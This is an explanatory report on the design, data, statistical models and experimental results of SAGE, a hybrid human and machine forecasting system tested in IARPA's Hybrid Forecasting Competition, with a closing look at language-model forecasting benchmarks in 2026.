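# SAGE: how a hybrid human and machine forecasting system was designed

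## What SAGE had to do and how it was judged

SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) was a forecasting system that assigned probabilities to the possible answers to questions about politics, conflict, economics, disease and natural events. It combined the judgment of several hundred people, mostly non-experts, with automatic statistical forecasts. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) built it with several universities and small firms. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the work and tested SAGE in 2018 and 2019 in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), the team's main paper, reported that in the second test season SAGE's best combined forecasts had about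 10% less error than those of a crowd without machine help.

SAGE used machine forecasts in two ways. First, it showed them to forecasters. A person who opened a question about an exchange rate, for example, could see a chart of past values with a statistical forecast drawn on it, and could follow or ignore that forecast. Second, SAGE included machine forecasts in the aggregation, the calculation that merges many forecasts of one question into a single forecast. A model's forecast had its own weight alongside the human ones, so it could affect the final probability even when few people had answered the question.

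### Why IARPA wanted a hybrid

IARPA had already funded forecasting by crowds and by models separately. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, research teams collected forecasts from large numbers of people and looked for better ways to combine them. The strongest ACE team, Good Judgment, beat the benchmark methods by more than 50%, according to *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), the HFC programme manager's briefing slides for prospective bidders. IARPA's Open Source Indicators programme used machines to produce daily forecasts of civil unrest in cities from more than 30,000 data feeds. The Defense Department's ICEWS system forecast insurgency and political instability by country and month. Each of these machine systems handled a fixed list of event types.

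IARPA's call for proposals, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)* (2016), described human forecasts as prone to bias and hard to scale, and machine forecasts as scalable but poorly suited to unusual or newly emerging issues. A crowd can consider whether a particular minister will resign even though no dataset covers the case, but each additional question takes more of people's time. A model can forecast another fifty interest rates with almost no extra work, but it has no data for forecasting the minister's resignation.

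Goldstein planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. He wanted more than people could comfortably cover, so that teams would have to decide where to use human attention. He also ruled out systems that only pooled human forecasts, models with no people involved, and simple averages of the two. People had to stay in the system because he thought intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved.

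In August 2017 IARPA gave contracts to three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California. The launch announcement, printed in Intelligence Community News as *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, also named MITRE, Good Judgment, Inc. and Cultivate Labs as independent testers. HRL's rival system, MATRICS, relied on incentives to keep its forecasters active (HRL Laboratories, *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, 2017). Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), written for the university, reported that only its Information Sciences Institute (ISI) and BBN remained as finalists by February 2020. IARPA had planned four years of research, but its programme page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, says the programme ended in May 2020, after nearly three years.

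Aram Galstyan led the SAGE team at ISI. The team also included researchers from Stanford, Fordham, Barnard College and the University of California, Irvine, as well as the independent forecasting specialists Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph. Predictive Heuristics, the firm of the political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, supplied the part of the system that turned a time series (one quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a monthly interest rate) into a forecast.

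### The form of a question

Each question in the HFC had two to five mutually exclusive answer options, an opening and a closing date, and a named source that would settle it. Forecasters assigned each option a probability, so that the total was 100%, and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked while the question was open.

In *SAGE*, a short paper for a public demonstration of the system, Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) gave two example questions. One asked for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019, with the options more than 21,750, between 20,550 and 21,750 inclusive, and less than 20,550. The other asked whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019, yes or no. For the Nikkei question, both a person and a model can use a long record of daily prices to work out how often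 the index moves by a given amount. The Pakistan question has no such series, so SAGE could at most show how often similar events had occurred, using event data (databases of dated political events).

The wording of each question had to leave no doubt about the outcome. A 2019 question on the price of gasoline in Nairobi, for instance, specified the food security database that would settle it, the fields in which to look up the price, and the hours each week when the testers would check for the figure. This precision also helped the machine side, because a program could use the question's text to search for the matching data.

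Of the 398 questions in the second season, 205 had two options and 154 had three or more ordered options, like the Nikkei ranges. The other 39 had three or more unordered options, such as the candidates in an election. Questions stayed open from two weeks to the whole eight months, with an average of 87 days.

### The rules that shaped the design

IARPA required the machine forecasts to come from an automatic system. Engineers could repair bugs, but they could not choose the data or model for a particular question by hand, or adjust a model's parameters to suit it. This rule applied only to the team's own system. Individual forecasters could build their own models and use them for their personal forecasts, as Beger and Ward (2018) pointed out in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*.

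New data sources also appeared mid-season, sometimes only a couple of hours before the questions that depended on them went live. SAGE had to find the series, read it and produce a forecast in that time. This favoured general methods that work tolerably well on data nobody has examined. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to a more stable setting, where a team can develop models for one familiar source.

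Each team had 40 official slots and up to 60 experimental ones. A slot was a series of combined forecasts made by a single method, so a team could run cautious and bold versions of the same calculation in parallel and compare them on identical questions. Teams could not change ten of the official slots, but they could alter key parameters in the other thirty. The experimental slots were for riskier ideas. Every slot needed a forecast for every question on every day from publication to resolution. With 398 questions open for 87 days on average, the official slots alone required roughly 1.4 million forecasts in a season, too many for any team to produce by hand.

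A team's "best slot" is chosen after the outcomes are known, and among dozens of similar methods some will do well partly by luck. Someone who had to commit to one method in advance should therefore expect a somewhat worse score than the best slot's.

### The Brier score

The testers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Write f for the probability on an option, and let o be 1 for the option that came true and 0 for every other. For a question with C options the score is

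(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_C − o_C)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in a wrong answer scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that puts 70% on the correct answer is off by 0.3 on each option, so it scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

The score also rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse 0.60, because the 30% chance of a full penalty outweighs the gain from being exactly right.

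A forecaster who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over C options scores (C − 1)/C. The correct option contributes (1 − 1/C)², each of the C − 1 others contributes (1/C)², and the sum simplifies to that fraction. The score is 0.50 for two options, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. A forecast with a higher score did worse than an even spread.

This ordinary score ignores the order of the options, which is a defect on a question like the Nikkei one. If the index closes in the top range, a forecaster who put probability on the middle range made a smaller mistake than one who put the same probability on the bottom range. The HFC therefore used a variant for ordered answers, which Beger and Ward describe. It divides the list at each gap between neighbouring options, adds up the probability on either side of each division, computes an ordinary two-option score for each division,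 and averages the results.

Take a forecast of 0.2 on low, 0.5 on middle and 0.3 on high. If middle is correct, the ordinary score is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. For the ordered score, the first division sets low (0.2) against middle and high together (0.8). The truth lies on the second side, so this division scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The second division sets low and middle (0.7) against high (0.3), the truth lies on the first side, and the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The average is 0.13. The same forecast gives these results for each possible outcome:

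| Correct answer | Ordinary score | Low against the rest | High against the rest | Ordered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Middle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| High | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Exchanging the first two probabilities gives a forecast of 0.5 on low, 0.2 on middle and 0.3 on high. If high is correct, the ordinary score is still 0.78, but the ordered score rises from 0.53 to 0.74 because more of the probability is on low, the option farthest from high.

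The formula (C − 1)/C does not hold for the ordered variant with more than two options. An even spread over three ordered options scores 0.22 if the middle one is correct and 0.56 if either end is. Average scores therefore depend on the mix of question types as well as on how hard the questions were, and they are comparable only on the same set of questions. Goldstein put the score of the best ACE methods at about 0.15, but SAGE's scores cannot be compared with that figure because SAGE faced different questions.

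Forecasts changed from day to day, so the testers averaged each question's daily scores over the days it was open, then averaged the results over all questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that averaging in two steps gives every question equal weight. In a single average over all days, a question open for 240 days would count about seventeen times as much as one open for 14. Within a question, every day counts equally, so a system scores better if it is right early.

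If a slot had no new forecast on a given day, its last one still counted, and a slot with no forecasts at all on a question was scored as if it had given every possible answer equal probability. An individual forecaster's last forecast also counted until they changed it. For the days before a person's first forecast on a question, the SAGE team filled in the median score of the forecasters in the same experimental group. The team then rescaled the scores for each question and day to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that people did not look skilled just because they chose easy questions.

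### The two trials

The first trial ran from 7 March to 7 September 2018 and began with unpaid volunteers. *HFC Challenge*, a notice on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, announced a second intake for mid-April because so many people wanted to join. But activity on the platform fell short of expectations, and from 2 May paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, joined the volunteers.

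Beger and Ward analysed the forecasts on 156 questions from the three months after 2 May. The paid newcomers had made 39,140 of the 46,956 human forecasts, about five in six. They were less accurate than the volunteers, with an average Brier score of 0.43 against 0.32. The gap persisted in most comparisons on similar questions, but it was small next to the differences between individual forecasters. The control group in this trial used a basic version of the SAGE website without charts or machine forecasts.

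The second trial, from April to November 2019, had a cleaner design. All the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk, through a recruitment firm that selected people with experience of long studies and removed those who wrote poor justifications. SAGE had 547 forecasters. Each earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts, including three updates of earlier ones where possible. They earned nothing extra for making more forecasts, but the most accurate could win prizes of $50 to $200 at the middle and end of the season.

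The control group of 538 people came from the same pool, and the HFC's test team ran it on a separate platform with no historical charts or machine forecasts. Its members made 79,611 forecasts, more than the 73,293 made by SAGE's own forecasters. A difference between the two groups could come from the training, the layout or the choice of questions on offer, as well as from the models. The two sets of combined forecasts were also not independent, because SAGE's best slot drew on the control group's forecasts as well as its own. IARPA had planned from the start to give the teams the benchmark crowd's forecasts as they came in.

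## Producing machine forecasts: data, models and question types

Most of SAGE's usable machine forecasts came from one automatic procedure. A program found the time series a question was about, extended it to the question's target date, and calculated the probability that its value would fall within each answer option. This worked for about 45% of the questions in the second trial. On those questions, the machine forecasts were about as accurate as human ones. Faulty data caused more of the bad forecasts than the choice of model did.

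### From a question's text to a forecast

SAGE's data platform downloaded series from a range of sources and kept them up to date. Beger and Ward explain that the platform found the data for each question by comparing the question's title with templates the team had written in advance. For example, one first-trial question asked for South Africa's long-term interest rate in July 2018. A template for such questions leaves the country and month blank, and the platform uses the country and month in the title to pick the series and the target date. The choice of data was therefore automatic, as the competition required.

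Interest rates and share prices came as series that a model could use directly, but the platform had to construct some other series from raw data. To forecast how many people the armed group Boko Haram would kill in a month, it first had to add up the deaths in a list of separate incidents.

A module called basil-ts then fitted a model and worked out how far ahead it had to forecast. If the latest published interest rate was for May, a question about July needed a forecast two steps ahead. When the platform's data was less current than its source, the model had to forecast further ahead than necessary, which made the result less certain.

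*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), a study of how volunteers used the machine forecasts, reports that SAGE updated its models whenever new figures arrived or a source revised old ones. This happened rarely for monthly series, so a question open for one or two months might get only one or two different machine forecasts, while a person could follow the news between updates.

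### Turning a forecast into option probabilities

A statistical model predicts a number, but an HFC question needed a probability for each answer. SAGE used the model's own estimate of its uncertainty to get from one to the other. It assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and were uncorrelated with each other. If the forecast is m and its standard error is s, the probability that the outcome falls between a and b is

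Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard errors from the centre.

The Nikkei question, for example, has boundaries at 20,550 and 21,750. If a model forecasts 20,900 with a standard error of 500, the lower boundary is 350 points, or 0.7 standard errors, below the forecast, and the upper boundary is 850 points, or 1.7 standard errors, above it. A normal distribution then puts 24.2% of the probability on the lowest option, 71.3% on the middle one and 4.5% on the highest.

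The probabilities depend on the standard error as well as the central forecast. In a random walk, where each day's change is independent of the last, the standard error grows with the square root of the number of days. Forecasting four times as far ahead would double the standard error to 1,000, and the three probabilities would become 36.3%, 43.9% and 19.8%. If a model's standard error is too small, its probabilities will be overconfident even if its central forecast is sound.

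The normal curve also fits some quantities poorly. Suppose a model forecasts three violent incidents next month with a standard error of four. The curve puts 23% of the probability below zero, though a count can't be negative. A builder has to reassign that probability or use a distribution made for counts, and the choice can substantially change the forecast for a yes-or-no question.

### Questions without a clear time series

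The share of questions with a usable series depended on what the testers asked. In the part of the first trial that Beger and Ward analysed, 55 of 156 questions had one, and 49 of those also had a machine forecast. In the second trial SAGE had charts and ARIMA forecasts for 177 of 398 questions. It sent the others to several different tools, which Benjamin and colleagues describe briefly:

- Tailored models covered some election results and the resignations of national leaders, using data other than time series.
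- Another tool drew on the answers to similar questions that had already closed.
- A further tool extracted relevant information from ICEWS, the event data coded from news reports.

The ICEWS tool translated a question into CAMEO, a standard set of codes for political events such as threats, protests and military attacks, and looked up how often events with related codes had occurred. Forecasters saw the result as a heat map, a grid with a row for each event code and a column for each period, shaded by frequency. For the question about an attack involving Pakistan, such a map could help a forecaster judge whether attacks were routine or rare. It provided a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but the forecaster still had to decide what had changed.

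These tools contributed little to the machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues report that the models for questions without a series either covered very few questions or were inaccurate.

The main procedure also used event data. Some questions asked for a count from ACLED, the database of political violence and protest, and the platform turned ACLED's records into a time series that a standard model could extend. Of the 49 first-trial questions that had a machine forecast, 11 used ACLED data and at least 30 others used economic or financial data, such as share prices, interest rates and oil production.

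### The models

SAGE's mainstay was automatic ARIMA. An ARIMA model usually works with the changes in a series instead of its levels, and predicts the next change from recent changes and recent forecasting errors. With one term of each kind the equation is

dₜ = c + φdₜ₋₁ + θeₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where dₜ is the change at time t, eₜ is the new error, and the program estimates c, φ and θ from the data. Suppose an interest rate has just risen from 7.0% to 7.2%, the last forecast was 0.1 points too low, and the estimates are c = 0, φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.2. The predicted change is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the forecast is 7.28%. The automatic version also decides how many past changes and errors to include, and whether to use changes at all, so nobody has to inspect the series.

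Exponential smoothing bases its forecast on a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink steadily with age. If the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it has 0.21 and the next 0.147. SAGE's version, known as ETS, could add a trend and a seasonal pattern. The random walk model is simpler. It predicts that the latest value will persist, with uncertainty that grows over time. It is a natural benchmark for exchange rates and share prices, because their next move is hard to predict from past ones.

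The M4 metalearning model had come second in the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. It measures features of a time series, such as the strength of its trend, and uses them to weight several standard methods. SAGE offered this model in its question charts along with ARIMA, ETS and the random walk.

For aggregation, SAGE used an ensemble based on the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Depending on the mix of waves, the ensemble used ARIMA, the M4 model or a small neural network that predicted each value from the previous one.

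The team later adopted "PHE2", a plain average of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts, from a pool of 28 candidate models. Averaging helps because the two models make different errors. If ARIMA puts 80% on the correct answer to a yes-or-no question and ETS puts 60%, their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.32, an average of 0.20, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.18. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores.

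Benjamin and colleagues found that PHE2 slightly beat the M4 model and clearly beat more complex ones, including a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences. ARIMA alone also did reasonably well. It is less clear which model was best, because they call the cosine-transform ensemble their strongest in their analysis of aggregation.

One advantage of simple models in this competition was that they needed little evidence. The team could compare models only on questions that had closed, and few had closed in the first months. Scores also varied widely from question to question. The machine forecasts in the first trial had an average score of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so an average over 50 questions is uncertain by about 0.05. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but small differences between good models still take a long time to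 detect.

The simple models also did not require knowing the data in advance, so they could handle the sources that appeared mid-season. PHE2 needed few resources to run, relied on less outside software and was less likely to break.

### How accurate the machine forecasts were

The machine forecasts were disappointing in the first trial, about level with the paid workers and clearly worse than the volunteers. The machine forecasts had an average score of 0.39, where lower is better. On the same questions, paid workers scored 0.39 without charts and 0.38 when they saw charts and machine forecasts, while the three volunteer groups scored between 0.23 and 0.32. The paid workers' overall average was higher, at 0.43, but it included questions that had no machine forecast.

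Results differed a great deal between data sources, as this selection from Beger and Ward's figures shows (lower is better):

| Subject or source | Questions | Machine | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, yes or no | 7 | 0.611 | 0.533 | 0.396 |
| ACLED, five options | 4 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.790 |
| Boko Haram killings | 2 | 0.355 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
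| OECD economic data | 7 | 0.430 | 0.534 | 0.356 |
| Share prices | 4 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.223 |
| OPEC oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 0.209 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.121 |

The machine did best compared with human forecasters on counts of violent events and hacking incidents. Beger and Ward suggest that it had better information on these questions, because few forecasters could turn a raw list of incidents into a monthly series. For food prices and oil production, people could look up recent figures, which were sometimes more recent or more accurate than the platform's.

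The ACLED results are harder to interpret. On the yes-or-no questions the machine scored 0.611, worse than the 0.50 an even split would have scored, and Beger and Ward suspect the step that converted forecasts into option probabilities. On the five-option questions it scored 0.371, which beat both groups of people but was not necessarily good. Under the ordered scoring rule, an even spread over five options scores anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, depending on which option comes true. There were only seven questions of one type and four of the other, so chance could also explain much of the difference between the two types.

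The machine forecasts did better in the second trial. Benjamin and colleagues compared ARIMA and PHE2 with human forecasts on the 153 questions that all their models covered. Both models beat the average human forecast. They did slightly worse than the best method for combining the forecasts of people who had seen charts but no machine forecasts, partly because a few machine forecasts were very bad.

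People and machines also tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between PHE2's scores and those of the best human combination was only 0.3, which gave the team a good reason to combine human and machine forecasts.

The team also looked for features of questions or data that would predict which source to trust on a given question, but found no clear pattern. Late in the season it trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to identify forecasts that would be clearly worse than an even spread. The model reached an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC here is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad forecast as riskier than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The AUC for identifying machine forecasts that would beat the best human combination was 0.60. Benjamin and colleagues thought this might have been enough to filter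 out likely bad forecasts, but the trial ended before they could try it.

### Faults in the data

A model cannot detect errors in its data, so it can produce a confident forecast from wrong data. Suppose the Nikkei series in the earlier example came from a faulty source that was 1,500 points too high. The forecast would be 22,400, still with a standard error of 500, and the top option would get 90% of the probability. If the index closed in the middle range, the ordered Brier score would be 0.82, compared with 0.06 with correct data.

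A similar problem arose in the first trial with a question about Iraq's crude oil production in May 2018. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, published the official figures in monthly PDF reports that the platform could not easily read, so the team used another source. Its figures differed so much from OPEC's that the chart showed Iraq's production in the wrong answer range, and the machine forecast started from the same figures.

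The machine forecast scored 0.25 on this question. Volunteers who saw both the chart and the forecast did worst, averaging 0.45 over 21 forecasts. Those who saw only the faulty chart did best, averaging 0.07, and the average was 0.11 for those who saw neither the chart nor the forecast. Each of the last two averages comes from only five forecasts, so the case is better evidence of how a data fault enters a system than of how people respond to one.

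Other faults were harder to notice. When the source of influenza counts changed, the platform stopped updating its charts. OECD and OPEC revised past figures, so a series could change after a model had used it. In the second trial, technical problems in the platform made many of the ACLED counts inaccurate. The team could often find such errors only by rebuilding a series by hand from its source.

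Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have put depth before breadth by covering fewer questions and spending more time on quality control. They had tried to cover as many questions as possible and had accepted marginal data to do so, which led to extreme forecasts that were occasionally very good but more often very bad. They also found that data quality mattered more than the choice of model. They had concentrated on models at first, but finding good enough ones proved easier than getting the data right.

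### Event data and one-off questions in 2026

Someone building a forecasting system can no longer rely on ICEWS for current events. A paper by Andrew Halterman, Andreas Beger and others, included in Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*, presents POLECAT as the intended successor to ICEWS. POLECAT is a dataset coded by machine from news reports in many languages. It replaced the public ICEWS data in April 2023, according to slides by Philip Schrodt of Parus Analytics.

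ACLED still collects data but now restricts access to them. Under its published rules, open accounts get only aggregated figures, researchers get records of individual events after a delay, and partners and paying licensees get weekly event records. The aggregated figures may be enough for a question about monthly totals, but a system that needs the latest individual events would need a higher level of access.

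The larger change is that language models can now forecast on questions like the one about Pakistan, for which SAGE had no good automatic forecast. They can search the news, reason about a particular case and give a probability. The best of these systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters on one-off questions.

ForecastBench is a running test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. It scores questions built from time series separately from questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Many of these market questions concern one-off events. In July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, the first named system to do so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on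 ForecastBench*. The lead was too small to rule out chance. The comparison also relied on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) raised a more basic objection to the market results. The forecasters received the current market price with each question, and none of the 527 on the leaderboard clearly beat that price after correction for multiple comparisons. A system could therefore rank highly by staying close to the price, with little judgment of its own.

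The forecasting site Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because professionals and AI systems there answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The difference had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system in summer 2026.

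Some of the methods behind these results resemble what SAGE tried for questions without a series. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, describes a survey of 39 developers who entered a tournament in autumn 2025. About a third of the prize winners had their systems look up similar questions that had already closed, and none of the non-winners did. Among the winners, those who calculated base rates explicitly tended to score higher. These are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that SAGE's tools drew on useful information and lacked a good way to apply it to a new case.

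Language models may also ease the kind of problem that spoiled the Iraqi oil forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes a system that read Ethiopian election results from Amharic PDFs. The system is from Preseen, a company he works with. He adds that such systems still fail on some web pages that people can read and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

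## Showing machine forecasts to human forecasters

SAGE's machine forecasts could improve a person's forecast only if that person looked at them and judged well when to follow them. In both trials, seeing a machine forecast made little difference to the average person's accuracy. Volunteers in the first trial gave the machine forecasts about 14% of the weight and their own views the rest. The team concluded that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters, but the evidence for this is weak. A half-hour training course had a clearer effect.

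### The question page

Forecasters chose from dozens of open questions, with search and filter tools to help them find topics they knew about. Benjamin and colleagues list the parts of a question's page from top to bottom:

1. The question and the rule for settling it, with the source, the value or event that counted, and the timing.
2. For some questions, a chart of past values. Depending on the forecaster's experimental group, the chart also had a machine forecast and controls for changing it.
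3. A slider for each answer option. The sliders forced the probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. A text box for the forecaster's reasons.
5. A comment thread, where people could read and answer each other's reasons.

The site also had a leaderboard, charts of the consensus forecast and a research tool that found news articles. Forecasters could therefore influence each other, and their forecasts were not fully independent even without a machine forecast.

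On the chart, a green line continued the past values to the target date, and a shaded band around it marked the 95% interval. Turning such a band into slider positions takes some skill. In the earlier Nikkei example, with a forecast of 20,900 and a standard error of 500, the band runs from about 19,920 to 21,880 and overlaps all three answer ranges, although the model gives the top range a probability of only 4.5%. Someone who looked only at the band could easily assign too much probability to that range, so a builder should print each option's probability beside the chart.

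### An optional benchmark

The team offered forecasters the machine forecast as a benchmark. It was meant to give them a starting point based on past data and discourage wild guesses. The team let them use it as much or as little as they liked because a crowd needs varied knowledge, including knowledge that no model contains.

One risk of this design is that people ignore the machine forecast. In earlier experiments on advice, people usually gave their own opinion too much weight and other people's too little. The opposite risk is that forecasters copy the machine forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that AI advice can improve individual decisions while reducing the variety of views on which collective judgment depends.

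A simple formula shows how large this loss can be. Suppose n forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 20 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error variance of their average forecast is 0.24σ², where σ² is each person's error variance. If a shared machine forecast raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance of the average becomes 0.62σ². The machine forecast would have to cut each person's error variance by about 60% just to offset the higher correlation.

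The team also expected some resistance to the machine forecasts because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's and to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suggest in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people particularly dislike being unable to step in when they suspect the algorithm is wrong.

In one experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test and were offered a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. Those who could adjust predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7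 on average. Both groups with some control predicted more accurately than the group without it.

SAGE's designers gave one group controls for changing the model. But anyone who saw a SAGE forecast could already depart from it, because people set their own forecasts with sliders. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, a comparable group saw a model's predictions and could use them freely. Their answers were about 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with about 19 for people who had not seen its predictions. Much of the benefit of control may therefore come from leaving the final answer to the forecaster, and extra controls may add little.

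### What each group saw

In the second trial, SAGE randomly assigned its forecasters to three conditions, B, C and D. A was the separate control group.

| Condition | People | What the page added |
|---|---|---|
| B | 190 | Chart of past values |
| C | 158 | Chart and ARIMA forecast |
| D | 199 | Chart and adjustable forecast |

People in condition D could switch to another model or change the period of data used to fit it. They could also enter their own mean and variance for the quantity, which the page turned into a forecast. For instance, if a forecaster expected the Nikkei to close around 21,000, with a standard deviation of 300, a normal curve would give 6.7% for the lowest range, 92.7% for the middle and 0.6% for the highest.

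Only 177 of the 398 questions had charts and ARIMA forecasts, so averaging over all questions shrinks any direct effect of the forecasts by more than half.

The first trial used the same labels for similar groups: A for the control group, B for charts, and C for charts with a machine forecast.

### Results of the first trial

Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart slightly improved a person's accuracy and that seeing a machine forecast slightly reduced it. These two factors, together with the type of question and whether the forecaster was a volunteer, explained about 1% of the variation in scores.

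The way the trial filled its groups makes even these small effects doubtful. When paid workers joined in May 2018, the organisers put them in group A or group C, never in group B. The chart-only group therefore consisted entirely of volunteers, who were more accurate in general. Comparing volunteers only with other volunteers removes this problem but exposes another, as these average Brier scores show (lower is better):

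| Forecasters | No chart or forecast available | Chart and forecast available |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, A (neither) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, B (chart) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, C (chart and forecast) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers, A (neither) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Paid workers, C (chart and forecast) | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Volunteers in the chart-only group beat those in group A by 0.05 both on questions with charts and on questions without them. The charts can't have directly caused the advantage on questions without them, so they may not have caused the advantage on the other questions either. Similarly, the machine forecasts can't directly explain much of group C's poor scores, because its volunteers did worse than group A's by 0.04 on questions where they saw forecasts and by 0.07 on questions where they saw none.

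Beger and Ward considered whether charts had taught people to think about past frequencies on every question, but group C also saw charts and showed no such benefit. The volunteers in each group may have differed in ability, although Beger and Ward do not settle on an explanation.

The paid workers offer a better comparison, because their two groups had the same average score on questions without data. On questions that had charts and machine forecasts, the workers who saw them scored only 0.01 better. These averages come from more than 11,000 forecasts, so the combined effect on paid workers was probably close to zero.

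People also gained little from seeing the machine forecasts when those forecasts were at their best. Beger and Ward picked out ten questions on which the machine forecasts beat every human group, scoring 55% better than the average across groups. Volunteers who had seen these forecasts still scored 24% worse than that average, so they evidently had not moved their own forecasts far towards the machine's.

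### Results of the second trial

The table below gives the standardized scores for each condition. Lower scores are again better, so the best quarter of scores are at or below the 25th percentile.

| Condition | Mean | Standard deviation | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (control) | −0.021 | 0.958 | −0.486 | −0.259 |
| B (chart) | 0.051 | 0.987 | −0.472 | −0.156 |
| C (chart and forecast) | 0.039 | 1.143 | −0.537 | −0.198 |
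| D (adjustable forecast) | 0.002 | 0.989 | −0.508 | −0.196 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores, so the typical forecaster did no better with SAGE's aids than on a platform without them. Condition C had the best score at the 25th percentile. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The advantage for skilled forecasters was largest on questions with charts, where those who saw machine forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group.

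A wider spread of scores could produce the same pattern without any special benefit for skilled people. If scores were normally distributed, the means and standard deviations alone would put condition C ahead of the control group by 0.065 at the 25th percentile, which lies 0.674 standard deviations below the mean. Its actual lead was 0.051. This check is rough because a tail of very bad forecasts skews the scores.

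Relying on the machine forecasts could itself have widened the spread in scores, because the forecasts were usually reasonable but occasionally very bad. Forecasters who used them would have scored well on some questions and badly on others, whatever their skill.

It is also unclear whether the 25th percentile describes the best people or just the best forecasts. Standardized individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, while averages over dozens of questions would normally vary much less from person to person. The standard deviations in the table are all close to 1, which suggests they describe individual scores. If so, the best quarter of scores need not come from the same people throughout. A sounder test would measure each person's skill on one set of questions and the effect of machine forecasts on another.

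Condition D had the best mean of the three SAGE groups, but its members did poorly on questions with charts, the only ones where they could adjust a model, and they rarely used the controls. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether control over a model reduces algorithm aversion, but it suggests that a builder should not expect people to use such controls unprompted.

### How much weight people gave the machine

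Abeliuk and colleagues estimated how far volunteers in the first trial moved towards the machine forecast. They treated each person's forecast y as a weighted average of that person's prior belief x and the machine forecast m:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

If α is 1, the person ignored the machine's forecast, and if α is 0, they copied it. SAGE did not ask people for a forecast before showing them the machine's, so the researchers had no record of their prior beliefs. They inferred these beliefs from the forecasts of volunteers who saw only charts. They assumed that both groups would have made similar forecasts without the machine, and looked for the α that best explained the difference between the groups' forecasts.

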